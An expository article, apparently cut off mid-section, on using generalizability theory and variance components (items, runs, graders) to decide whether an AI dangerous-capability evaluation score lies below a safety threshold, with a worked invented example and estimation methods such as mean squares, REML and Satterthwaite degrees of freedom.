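# Variance components and the decision whether an AI evaluation score is below a threshold

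## The decision, the design and the sources of variation

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses and usually reports the average. The individual scores vary for several reasons, such as the difficulty of the questions or the strictness of whoever marks the answers. Statisticians split this variation into variance components, one for each source. An analyst can use these components to work out how far the average may be from the one a much larger test would give. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues made this method the core of generalizability theory, a framework for educational and psychological tests, in the 1960s and early 1970s, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

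Some evaluations support a decision about safety. A developer measures how much help its model gives with dangerous tasks, and treats a score below some threshold as a sign that the danger is small enough for ordinary safeguards. Anthropic, for example, switched on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Because its evaluation scores had risen, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model posed this danger, and called the step precautionary.

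### The true score and the observed average

The threshold applies to the model's true score, but the assessor sees only an observed average. Inspectors of physical goods have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), counts a product as conforming if the true value of the relevant property lies within the permitted limits; one of its examples is the concentration of mercury in a sample of waste water. The inspector has to decide from a measured value, which may fall on the other side of the limit from the true value.

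The true score of an AI evaluation needs more definition than a mercury concentration does. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population and defines the true score as the mean over that population. The average over the questions in the evaluation estimates this mean. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such analyses, likewise treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result.

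"True" here means the average that the same kind of test would give if it were repeated forever, and that average can still be wrong about the danger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high but whose readings agree perfectly with one another. Similarly, if every possible grader overlooks the same kind of harmful answer, variance analysis cannot reveal the error.

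### Items, runs, graders and how they combine

The model under test is the AI system whose score the assessor compares with the threshold. An item is one question, task or prompt in the evaluation, such as a request for help with a hazardous procedure. A run is one fresh response by the model to an item. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal the first time and usable instructions the second. A grader is a person or a language model that scores responses, and much of the literature calls a language model in this role a judge. *AILuminate* (2025), the founding paper of a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, attributes the benchmark's considerable uncertainty to items, graders and runs, because the prompts are a subset of infinitely many possible ones, the evaluator is imperfect, and responses vary from one attempt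 to the next.

When a language model grades responses, its scores depend on its instructions as well as on the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a single judge model and varied only the wording of its instructions, across 400 harmful behaviours and six models under test. The share of responses that the judge counted as harmful changed by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points even when the rewording kept the substance of the instructions the same.

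A factor is a source of variation in the design, such as items, runs or graders. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when three graders each score the responses to every item. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other. Runs are nested in items because the second response to item 7 has no counterpart among the responses to item 8. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, as when a grader is lenient in general but severe on chemistry questions.

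The remaining distinction, between fixed and random factors, causes most of the trouble. A factor is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels used, and random if those levels represent a wider population. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, treats the writing tasks and individual raters as random, since it regards them as samples from larger universes, and the type of rater, human or AI, as fixed.

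This choice is part of defining the true score and cannot be made from the data. Where the choice concerns items, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the interval for generalized accuracy also has to allow for the selection of the questions.

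It is harder to decide whether to treat graders as fixed or random. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random and judge models as fixed, arguing that researchers pick their judges deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of models. Yet Messing's confidence intervals include a term for the spread between judges, so that they cover judges the evaluation did not use. The label therefore matters less to a verdict than whether the standard error, the typical distance between the observed average and the true score, includes the spread between graders.

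### The score equation

Take a design in which graders are crossed with items and runs, and runs are nested in items. The score that grader $g$ gives to run $r$ on item $i$ is

$$Y_{irg} = \mu + a_i + b_{r(i)} + c_g + d_{ig} + e_{irg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true score. The item effect $a_i$ is how far item $i$ tends to score above or below $\mu$, and $b_{r(i)}$ is how far a particular response tends to score above or below the average for that item. The grader effect $c_g$ is how lenient or severe grader $g$ is in general, and the interaction $d_{ig}$ is how much more lenient or severe than usual that grader is on item $i$. The residual $e_{irg}$ is the remaining variation, which comes from a grader's particular reaction to one response and from inconsistency.

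Language models used as judges can be very inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored responses to 29 questions over 50 trials. Differences between questions accounted for only 55.3% of the variance in scores. The other 44.7% came from the judges scoring the same material differently from one trial to the next.

Each effect has mean zero over its population, and its variance is called a variance component, written $\sigma^2$ with a subscript for its source. Analysts estimate the components from mean squares, which are scaled sums of squared deviations. This requires repeated runs of each item, because with a single run they could not separate the item's effect from chance variation between responses, or a grader's tendency to score a particular item high or low from the residual. Anand (2026) collects three replicates of each language-model judgment for the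 same reason in *Ask Which, Not How Good*.

### The variance of the average

Averaging the equation over $n_i$ items, $n_r$ runs per item and $n_g$ graders leaves the true score $\mu$ unchanged and turns every other term into an average of independent draws. An average of $n$ independent draws with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the remaining step is to count the draws averaged in each term.

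There are $n_i$ item effects. There are $n_i n_r$ run effects, however many graders take part, since all the graders read the same responses. There are $n_g$ grader effects, however many items they mark. Each pairing of an item with a grader has its own interaction, which makes $n_i n_g$ of them, and each single score has its own residual, which makes $n_i n_r n_g$. The effects are independent of one another, so their variances add:

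$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_i n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}}}{n_i n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_i n_r n_g}$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Four of the five terms shrink as the evaluation gains items. The grader term is divided only by the number of graders, so adding items does not reduce it.

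Because of the divisors, a component can be large in single scores but hardly matter in the average. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, the noise between repeated calls and the leftover error within cells are both large for single items, but each contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean because the mean averages over so many separate draws.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluation scores each response from 0 (no useful help with a dangerous task) to 1 (full help), and the threshold is 0.50. The model answers 100 items, with 3 runs per item. Three graders each score every response, giving 900 scores with an observed average of 0.44. The table gives the variance components and the results of applying the formula to them.

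| Source | Variance component | Number of separate effects | Contribution to variance of average | Share of that variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.040 | 100 | 0.000400 | 27% |
| Runs within items | 0.030 | 300 | 0.000100 | 7% |
| Graders | 0.0027 | 3 | 0.000900 | 62% |
| Items by graders | 0.010 | 300 | 0.000033 | 2% |
| Residual | 0.020 | 900 | 0.000022 | 2% |
| Total | 0.1027 | | 0.001456 | 100% |

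The standard error is the square root of 0.001456, or about 0.038. Graders have by far the smallest variance component, under 3% of the variance of a single score. Their standard deviation is about 0.05, so a typical grader scores about five points out of a hundred higher or lower than the others. That is small compared with what the rewording experiment found. But there are only three graders to average over, so they account for nearly two thirds of the uncertainty.

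Treating the 900 scores as independent observations would give a standard error of about 0.011 (the square root of 0.1027/900), less than a third of the correct value. Miller warns against a version of this mistake, treating repeated answers to one question as if they came from separate questions.

The grader term belongs in the sum because a threshold decision depends on absolute error, the error in a score's own level. Relative error matters only for comparing models, where a grader's general severity cancels out because it lowers both scores equally. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, one judge awards 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s. The two may rank models identically and still disagree about the level of every score. Much of the statistical work on language-model evaluation is about rankings, so its formulas do not apply directly to threshold decisions. Anand's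 error formula, for instance, is for differences between systems scored on the same items by the same judges, so it correctly has no term for general severity.

### The upper-bound rule

The upper bound is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of the score. With a normal approximation it is

$$U = \bar{Y} + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

The factor is 1.645, rather than the 1.96 used for two-sided intervals, because only an error in one direction would lead the assessor to call a dangerous model safe. Under the basic rule, the assessor declares the score below the threshold if $U$ is below it. If the true score were exactly 0.50 and the standard error were right, the assessor would wrongly declare it below the threshold in about 5% of repeated evaluations, and less often if the true score were higher.

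In the example, $U$ is 0.44 + 1.645 × 0.038 = 0.503. This is above the threshold of 0.50, so the rule does not give the verdict "below", even though the observed average is six points under the threshold. The evaluation has failed to rule out that the model is above 0.50, but this does not show that the model is above 0.50.

Suppose instead that the conclusion concerns only these three graders. The grader term then drops out, but the item-by-grader term stays, because the same graders would interact differently with another sample of items. The variance falls to 0.000556, the standard error to 0.024 and the upper bound to 0.479, so the same scores now give the verdict "below".

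The 0.503 deserves limited weight because the factor of 1.645 treats the variance components as known, and three graders are very few for estimating how much graders differ. Even if the components were known, a verdict that depends on a difference of 0.003 would be fragile.

### Four views and two disputes

Researchers differ over how much of this a threshold decision needs. One view, reflected in Miller's formulas, is that it is enough to count the variation from sampling items and runs, and to treat the scoring procedure as part of the test. Messing holds that other judges and prompt wordings could easily have been used, and that a standard error which ignores the variation they add to scores is too small. Keller and colleagues propose fitting a single generalized linear mixed model to the results. This is a regression with fixed and random effects for scores such as right or wrong, usually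 on the log-odds scale. Another view is that an assessor can certify the threshold with a bound on the true score that does not require splitting the variance by source.

These positions differ on two points. The first is whether variance components estimated on some models hold for another. A grader may be harsh on one model only. Anand's analysis of language-model judges includes a separate term for this effect, which adding more items cannot reduce. Messing acknowledges that his decomposition omits interactions between the model under test and the judge. An assessor who takes the example's 0.0027 from earlier models assumes that the new model causes no unusual disagreement.

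The other dispute is about which decision rule to use, given the uncertainty. An assessor could compare the plain average with the threshold, require the upper bound to fall below the threshold, or set a guard band, a margin by which the observed score must fall below the threshold before it counts as below. In the example, the average is below the threshold regardless of how the assessor treats the graders, but the upper bound is below it only if the assessor treats the three graders as fixed.

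## How nested variance components are estimated

An analyst estimates the variance components in the example from the 900 scores, using five mean squares. Each mean square measures how much one kind of average varies, such as the three graders' average scores, and usually depends on several components. The analyst writes each expected mean square, which is the mean square's average over many repetitions of the evaluation, in terms of the components. The analyst then sets the expected mean squares equal to the observed ones and solves for the components.

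### Expected mean squares

Consider the average score that each grader gives to the 300 responses. All three graders read the same responses to the same items, so the item and run effects shift their averages equally and cancel out of the differences between them. Those differences come from each grader's own effect, the average of that grader's 100 interactions with items, and the average of 300 residuals. The sample variance of the three averages therefore has the expected value

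$$\sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}}}{100} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{300}$$

The mean square for graders is this sample variance multiplied by 300, the number of scores in each average. Its expected value is the residual component, plus 3 times the interaction component, plus 300 times the grader component.

The other equations follow in the same way. Each item's average comes from nine scores. The graders' general severity cancels between items because the same three graders score all of them, but run effects, interactions and residuals still add to the differences between item averages. Runs of a single item differ only in their run effects and residuals. The analyst computes the interaction mean square from what remains of each item-and-grader average after removing the item's and the grader's own averages, and the residual mean square from the variation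 that none of these averages explains.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Observed mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 99 | 0.50 | $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} + n_g\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + n_r\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}} + n_r n_g\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ |
| Runs within items | 200 | 0.11 | $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} + n_g\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ |
| Graders | 2 | 0.86 | $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} + n_r\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}} + n_i n_r\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$ |
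| Items by graders | 198 | 0.05 | $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} + n_r\sigma^2_{\text{item×grader}}$ |
| Residual | 400 | 0.02 | $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ |

The degrees of freedom of a mean square are the number of independent deviations used to compute it. Three grader averages give two degrees of freedom, because their deviations from the common mean add up to zero, so any two determine the third.

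To find the components, the analyst sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and starts with the simplest equation:

- Residual: 0.02
- Items by graders: (0.05 − 0.02)/3 = 0.010
- Runs within items: (0.11 − 0.02)/3 = 0.030
- Graders: (0.86 − 0.05)/300 = 0.0027
- Items: (0.50 − 0.11 − 0.05 + 0.02)/9 = 0.040

The last line adds 0.02 back because the run and interaction mean squares both contain the residual, so subtracting both removes it twice. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a tutorial that first appeared in 1992, gives the corresponding equations for students who answer essay prompts and raters who mark all the essays. Brennan refers readers to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) for the full theory.

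The same equations give a shortcut to the standard error. Substituting them into the formula for the variance of the average leaves only three mean squares:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{MS_{\text{item}} + MS_{\text{grader}} - MS_{\text{item×grader}}}{n_i n_r n_g} = \frac{0.50 + 0.86 - 0.05}{900} = 0.001456$$

With the three graders fixed, the variance is the item mean square divided by 900. The analyst could therefore calculate the standard error of 0.024 from the spread of the 100 item averages, without separating any components.

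### How little three graders reveal

The grader mean square of 0.86 would arise if the three graders awarded averages of roughly 0.39, 0.44 and 0.49. Three averages are too few to judge well how much graders in general differ. For normally distributed scores, a mean square multiplied by its degrees of freedom and divided by its expected value follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal draws. Von Davier (2024), in *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation*, derives from this that a variance estimate with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has a variance of $2\sigma^4/\nu$. Its standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{2/\nu}$ times $\sigma^2$, the quantity it estimates. That is 10% for the interaction mean square, which has 198 degrees of freedom, and 100% for the grader mean square, which has 2.

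A chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom falls between 0.0506 and 7.378 in 95% of cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the expected grader mean square runs from 2 × 0.86/7.378 = 0.23 to 2 × 0.86/0.0506 = 34. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 300 gives an interval for the grader component of about 0.0006 to 0.11. This treats the 0.05 as known, which matters little because its uncertainty is small compared with that of the 0.86. A typical grader could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 34 points out of a hundred away from the average grader.

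The verdict depends on where in this range the component lies. With the normal factor of 1.645, a component of 0.0006 would give an upper bound of 0.485, and the assessor would declare the score below the threshold of 0.50. A component of 0.11 would give an upper bound of 0.76, and the assessor would not. Few people would believe that competent graders differ by 34 points, but they would be relying on experience with graders rather than on these 900 scores.

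More items would not narrow the interval much, since its degrees of freedom depend only on the number of graders. With ten graders and the same mean squares, the interval for the component would run from 0.0012 to 0.0094, so the upper limit would still be about eight times the lower one.

### Degrees of freedom for the combined standard error

The factor of 1.645 in the upper bound assumes that the standard error is known. Analysts who estimate the standard error from a single mean square usually take the factor from a t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when there are few degrees of freedom. The example's standard error combines three mean squares with 99, 2 and 198 degrees of freedom, so it is not obvious which t distribution to use.

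Satterthwaite proposed an answer in papers of 1941 and 1946. The method treats the combined variance estimate as if it followed a scaled chi-square distribution, and chooses the degrees of freedom that give this distribution the right variance. Von Davier's account of the derivation takes two steps. If the mean squares are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of the separate $2\sigma^4/\nu$ terms. Setting that sum equal to the variance of a single estimate with unknown degrees of freedom, and solving, gives the formula. The University of Idaho, in notes for a statistics course, gives it for any weighted combination of mean squares, including combinations in which one of them has a minus sign:

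$$\nu = \frac{\left(\sum_k a_k MS_k\right)^2}{\sum_k (a_k MS_k)^2/\nu_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the weight of mean square $k$. The common divisor of 900 cancels, so in the example

$$\nu = \frac{(0.50 + 0.86 - 0.05)^2}{0.50^2/99 + 0.86^2/2 + 0.05^2/198} = \frac{1.716}{0.372} \approx 4.6$$

The standard error therefore has fewer than five degrees of freedom, even with 900 scores. This raises the one-sided 95% factor from 1.645 to about 2.05 and the upper bound from 0.503 to 0.518. If the three graders are treated as fixed, the standard error has 99 degrees of freedom, the factor is 1.66, and the upper bound stays at 0.479.

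The corrected bound is better than the uncorrected one, but the approximation is weak here. According to von Davier, Satterthwaite warned that it may be poor unless each component has at least a moderate number of degrees of freedom. One reason is that the formula requires the squares of the true variances, and the analyst substitutes the squares of their estimates. Von Davier's algebra implies that with two degrees of freedom, the squared estimate is on average twice the squared true value, and von Davier proposes a correction for such cases.

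Another problem is that when graders agree by chance, the estimated standard error is too small and Satterthwaite's formula also reduces the factor that multiplies it. Suppose that the true components are those in the example, but the three graders happen to award similar averages, so that their mean square is 0.20 instead of 0.86. Under the chi-square distribution, a value this low or lower would occur in about a fifth of evaluations. The standard error would fall to 0.027. The formula would give it nearly 19 degrees of freedom, because the graders' noisy mean square now makes up less of the total, and the factor would fall to 1.73. With the same observed average of 0.44, the upper bound would be 0.487 and the verdict would be "below".

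### Unbalanced data and restricted maximum likelihood

The equations so far assume a balanced design, in which every grader scores every run and every item has the same number of runs. Real evaluations have missing scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 210 short answers against ten-element checklists, and for 30 of them its output did not contain ten readable verdicts. All 30 came from three of the fifteen questions, including every answer to two of them.

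Gaps like these disrupt the cancellation that the mean squares depend on. A grader who missed the items where the model helps most will have a low average and appear severe. Analysts have adapted mean squares to unbalanced data in several ways, but Searle (1995), in *An overview of variance component estimation*, notes that the only optimum property the method then keeps is unbiasedness, meaning that its estimates are right on average. Searle adds that likelihood-based methods were replacing it by 1995.

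Maximum likelihood chooses the component values that make the observed scores most probable, usually assuming normal distributions. It can use whatever scores exist, but it underestimates components for factors with few levels because it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ instead of $n - 1$. Observations lie closer to their own sample mean than to the true mean, so dividing by $n$ gives too small a variance, and dividing by $n - 1$ corrects this. In the worked example in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model* (Corbeil and Searle, 1976), the maximum likelihood estimate for a factor with two levels was about half the mean-square estimate.

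For the invented evaluation, maximum likelihood would estimate the grader component at about 0.0020, compared with 0.0027 from the mean squares. With the factor of 1.645, the upper bound would be 0.498, just below the threshold, instead of 0.503, above it. An assessor who used ordinary maximum likelihood could therefore report the opposite verdict from the same scores. Neither bound allows for the small number of degrees of freedom.

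Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) removes the bias. Patterson and Thompson (1971) developed it in *Recovery of Inter-Block Information when Block Sizes are Unequal* for experiments in which each block receives only some of the treatments. Instead of the likelihood of all the data, they maximised the likelihood of selected error contrasts, which are combinations of observations in which the fixed effects cancel. The only fixed effect in the example is the true score $\mu$, which cancels in the difference between any two scores, so that difference is an error contrast. REML estimates the components without estimating $\mu$, so it does not lose a degree of freedom as maximum likelihood does.

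Corbeil and Searle extended the calculation to unbalanced designs with any mixture of fixed and random factors. They showed algebraically that REML gives the same answers as the mean squares for four kinds of balanced design, and they found the same agreement in numerical examples of other designs, so REML would reproduce the example's components. When they removed two of the eighteen observations from their worked example, the ratio of the two-level factor's variance to the residual variance was 18.57 by REML, 18.42 by an adapted mean-square method and 9.33 by ordinary maximum likelihood.

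With so few missing scores, the choice between REML and adapted mean squares hardly matters. REML is more practical because one rule covers every pattern of missing scores, including the irregular patterns that arise when graders divide the work. But it does not correct for missing scores that are related to what the scores would have been. If graders fail mostly on long responses, and long responses contain the most dangerous help, the average is biased and no variance estimate will reveal it.

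### Bayesian estimation

A Bayesian analyst gives each component a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before seeing the scores, and combines it with the likelihood to obtain a posterior distribution. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes empirical Bayes, which keeps only the best-supported value of each component, from full Bayes, which keeps the whole posterior. In a simulation in the lab's chapter, with only one right-or-wrong response to each item, the posterior for the spread of abilities was wide.

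A fully Bayesian analysis is particularly useful when the data are unbalanced and there are few graders. A REML analysis usually treats its estimate of the grader component as known when computing the standard error, and then needs a correction such as Satterthwaite's. A Bayesian analysis averages over the component's plausible values, so the upper bound for $\mu$ already includes the uncertainty about that component. It can also use earlier evidence, which helps when some graders have scored only a few items.

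The drawback of this method is that, with only three graders, the result depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst holds the other components at their estimates and gives equal prior weight to every possible standard deviation between graders, the posterior median for that standard deviation is about 0.11, about twice the mean-square estimate of 0.05. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.05, which favors small values, gives a median of about 0.05. Equal weight on every possible variance gives no usable answer, because three graders do not provide enough evidence against enormous values for the posterior to have a finite total. An assessor who uses this method for a threshold decision should therefore publish the prior and the bounds that other reasonable priors would give.

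### Negative estimates

A mean-square estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the variance itself cannot. The grader estimate is negative whenever the grader mean square is smaller than the interaction mean square. In the example, this would happen in about 63% of evaluations if graders did not differ in severity, and in about 6% if the true grader component were 0.0027. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), attributes negative estimates to sampling variability. It notes that mean-square, likelihood and Bayesian estimates usually agree closely unless negative estimates occur, and that analysts often replace these with zero before planning further measurements.

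Replacing a negative estimate with zero is a choice that affects the verdict. The mean-square method is right on average only because its underestimates balance its overestimates, so an analyst who sets every negative estimate to zero will overestimate the component on average. In this single evaluation, however, zero can be an underestimate. Setting the grader component to zero lowers the upper bound to about 0.479, the same as treating the three graders as fixed, so an assessor who had decided to count variation between graders would end up leaving it out because these three happened to agree.

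Setting a component to zero can also change the others. In Corbeil and Searle's balanced example, maximum likelihood gave a negative interaction component, which their algorithm replaced with zero. They point out that this removes the factor from the model, and the procedure then re-estimates the remaining components. The mean-square estimate of the same interaction was 22.3, compared with a residual of 69.8, and they considered removing the interaction radical.

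Instead of setting a negative estimate to zero, the analyst can leave it in the sum, which keeps the sum unbiased but makes the standard error slightly smaller than setting it to zero would. A Bayesian prior keeps the component above zero and allows for values that the scores cannot rule out. The analyst can also take the grader component from earlier work with more graders, if there is reason to think that value applies. For a safety threshold, zero is the hardest option to defend when the estimate has only two degrees of freedom. With 198 degrees of freedom, however, a slightly negative interaction estimate would be good evidence that the interaction is small.

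### Components that a design cannot separate

Some components stay merged however many scores the evaluation collects. The example's residual of 0.020 combines a grader's particular reaction to one response with the same grader's inconsistency, and only a second scoring of the same responses would separate the two. With one run per item, the item and run components would also merge, into 0.070, and the interaction and the residual into 0.030. (Cached responses, where the software returns a stored copy in place of a fresh run, have a similar effect, since they hide the variation between runs.)

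With one run per item, the formula divides the item and run components by the same number, so their sum is enough to calculate the standard error of the design that produced the data. Merging them matters when the analyst wants to predict the standard error of a different design. If all of the 0.070 came from items, extra runs per item would not reduce its contribution, but if all of it came from runs, three runs per item would cut its contribution to a third.

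A more serious merger of components occurs when graders are nested within items. Suppose that each item had its own three graders, 300 people in all. No grader would score more than one item, so the analyst could not tell whether a low score came from a grader who was severe in general or only on that item. The data would yield one component of 0.0127, the sum of the grader and interaction components. In a later evaluation where three graders each score all 100 items, the grader part would be divided by 3 but the interaction part by 300. Their combined contribution to the variance of the average could then be anywhere from 0.00004 to 0.0042, depending on how the 0.0127 splits between them. Brennan describes the same confounding for raters nested within essay prompts. He recommends fully crossed designs for studies that estimate components, because analysts can use crossed data to predict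 the error of nested designs, but not the reverse.

With a single grader, there is no grader component to estimate. Zhu shows that errors the grader repeats across one response's checklist become part of the apparent differences between responses, errors it repeats on one checklist element become part of that element's difficulty, and the rest join the residual. Zhu had constructed the responses, and so knew the right answers and could count the mistakes. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, erred on 4.72% of its verdicts and credited responses with 0.46 elements too many on average. Yet the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones. The thirteen questions that remained are too few to exclude a modest difference, so Zhu does not conclude that errors leave the coefficient unchanged. But an analyst who had only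 the grader's verdicts could not have detected its leniency, which moves an average directly towards or away from a threshold.

### The design study formula

Once the components are separate, an analyst can use them to project the standard error of a planned evaluation. In generalizability theory, this projection is called a decision study or design study, and the study that supplied the components is called a generalizability study. For the example's design, the projected standard error is the square root of the earlier formula for the variance of the average, with the planned numbers of items, runs and graders, $n_i'$, $n_r'$ and $n_g'$, in place of the actual ones. If the plan gives each item its own graders, the analyst divides the grader component by $n_i' n_g'$, the total number of graders. In Brennan's essay example, using the same two raters for all three prompts gives an absolute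 error variance of 0.12. Assigning a different pair of raters to each prompt lowers it to 0.10 with the same number of markings.

The best use of a budget depends on which variance component is largest. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* reports an assessment in which raters hardly differed. The rater component was 0.003, while the interaction between persons and tasks was 0.493. Five tasks with three raters each (fifteen markings per person) would give an absolute error variance of 0.13, while ten tasks with one rater (ten markings) would give 0.08. Using more tasks and fewer graders in the same way would make the invented AI evaluation worse, because graders contribute most of its uncertainty.

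A projection has all the uncertainty of the components used to calculate it. The 0.0027 from three graders is as unreliable in a design study as it was in the original standard error, and a precise-looking table of projected errors can hide this. Studies with more graders give more reliable estimates. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models rate depression from 189 interviews, combining 11 models, five instructions, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript into 330 raters. Lin treated all these factors as crossed and random and estimated the components from expected mean squares. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between the people interviewed for 10.5%. The design studies used a dependability coefficient, which is the share of variance that reflects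 the person when the level of the score matters. It was 0.11 for a single model with one instruction, format and transcript version, and 0.53 for an average over all the models, instructions and formats with one transcript version.

The 11 models give ten degrees of freedom for the differences between them. By the chi-square calculation, the true mean square could still be anywhere from about half to three times its observed value. The models were also a convenience sample, since Lin used open models of up to 21 billion parameters whose weights were already on the workstation. The 30.0% therefore describes small open models under a deliberately broad set of instructions. An assessor who grades with a few carefully tested frontier models would need a new estimate.

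## The view that sampling variation in items and runs is enough

An assessor who claims only that the model scores below 0.50 with these three graders and these prompt wordings does not need to estimate variance components. With the graders fixed, the assessor needs only the simple standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 100 item averages divided by 10, the square root of the number of items. In the invented example it is 0.0236, which gives the upper bound of 0.479 and the verdict "below". Miller recommends the same calculation for evaluations that repeat each question.

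### Why the item averages are enough

Let $\bar{Y}_i$ be the average of all the scores for item $i$, and $s^2$ the sample variance of these averages. If the items are independent draws from a population and every item goes through the same procedure, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_i)}{n_i}$$

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{s^2}{n_i}\right] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}_i)}{n_i}$$

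The first line holds because $\bar{Y}$ is an average of $n_i$ independent draws, and the second because a sample variance is right on average. So $s^2/n_i$ estimates the variance of the score, whatever the noise within an item consists of. In the example, the variance of an item average is

$$0.040 + \frac{0.030}{3} + \frac{0.010}{3} + \frac{0.020}{9} = 0.0556$$

The four terms come from items, runs, the item-by-grader interaction and the residual. Dividing their sum by 100 gives 0.000556, which matches the component formula without its grader term. The spread of the item averages already includes the run and grading noise, so an analyst who adds another term for that noise counts it twice and gets a standard error of 0.027. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found milder double counting in their own bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by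 resampling the data. Their bootstrap redraws the items and then the runs within each item, which made their simulated intervals 0.3% to 4.8% wider.

The simple standard error has 99 degrees of freedom, compared with fewer than five for the one that includes the spread between graders. It does not require the noise to be normal or equally large for every item, and it uses no variance components from earlier models, which might not apply to this one. It does require the procedure to stay the same throughout. If a grader becomes stricter during the day, items marked in the same hour share an error and are no longer independent.

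### NIST's two targets

The proof treats the items as a sample, which fits only one of the two targets that Keller and colleagues define. For generalized accuracy, the score on all similar questions, the squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_i (\bar{Y}_i-\bar{Y})^2$$

For benchmark accuracy, the score on this fixed set of questions, only variation within items counts:

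$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n_i^2}\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{n_r}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the sample variance of item $i$'s run scores, each averaged over the graders. The first formula works even with one run per item, but the second needs at least two.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, explains why differences between items drop out of the second formula: a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. Ye gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 0.5 every time, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error at all. With 100 such problems, the first formula would still give a standard error of about 0.05. NIST likewise reports that the simple method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but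 unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. (Mixed models narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further, at the price of extra assumptions.)

Other targets lie in between. If the 100 items are a random half of a bank of 200 and the claim concerns the whole bank, differences between items contribute half as much, because the evaluation has already covered half the bank. The table applies the factor of 1.645 to each target in the example.

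| Target of the claim | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 items, these graders | 0.011 | 0.458 |
| A bank of 200 items, these graders | 0.018 | 0.470 |
| All similar items, these graders | 0.024 | 0.479 |
| All similar items, all similar graders | 0.038 | 0.503 |

(The 0.011 in the first row matches the figure from wrongly treating all 900 scores as independent, but only by coincidence.)

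Ye recommends the fixed target for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing models on the same problems, and the wider target when the problems represent a population of tasks. A safety threshold nearly always concerns such a population, since a malicious user will not keep to the 100 requests in the evaluation. If a developer defined its threshold on a frozen set of items, the first row would be correct, but a score below that threshold would be less informative about the danger.

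### Related items

The simple standard error is too small when items come in groups, such as several versions of one request. Miller's paper was an early statement of the remedy for language-model evaluations, the clustered standard error, which the social sciences already used. With $s_i$ for the score on item $i$ and $c$ for a group of related items, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

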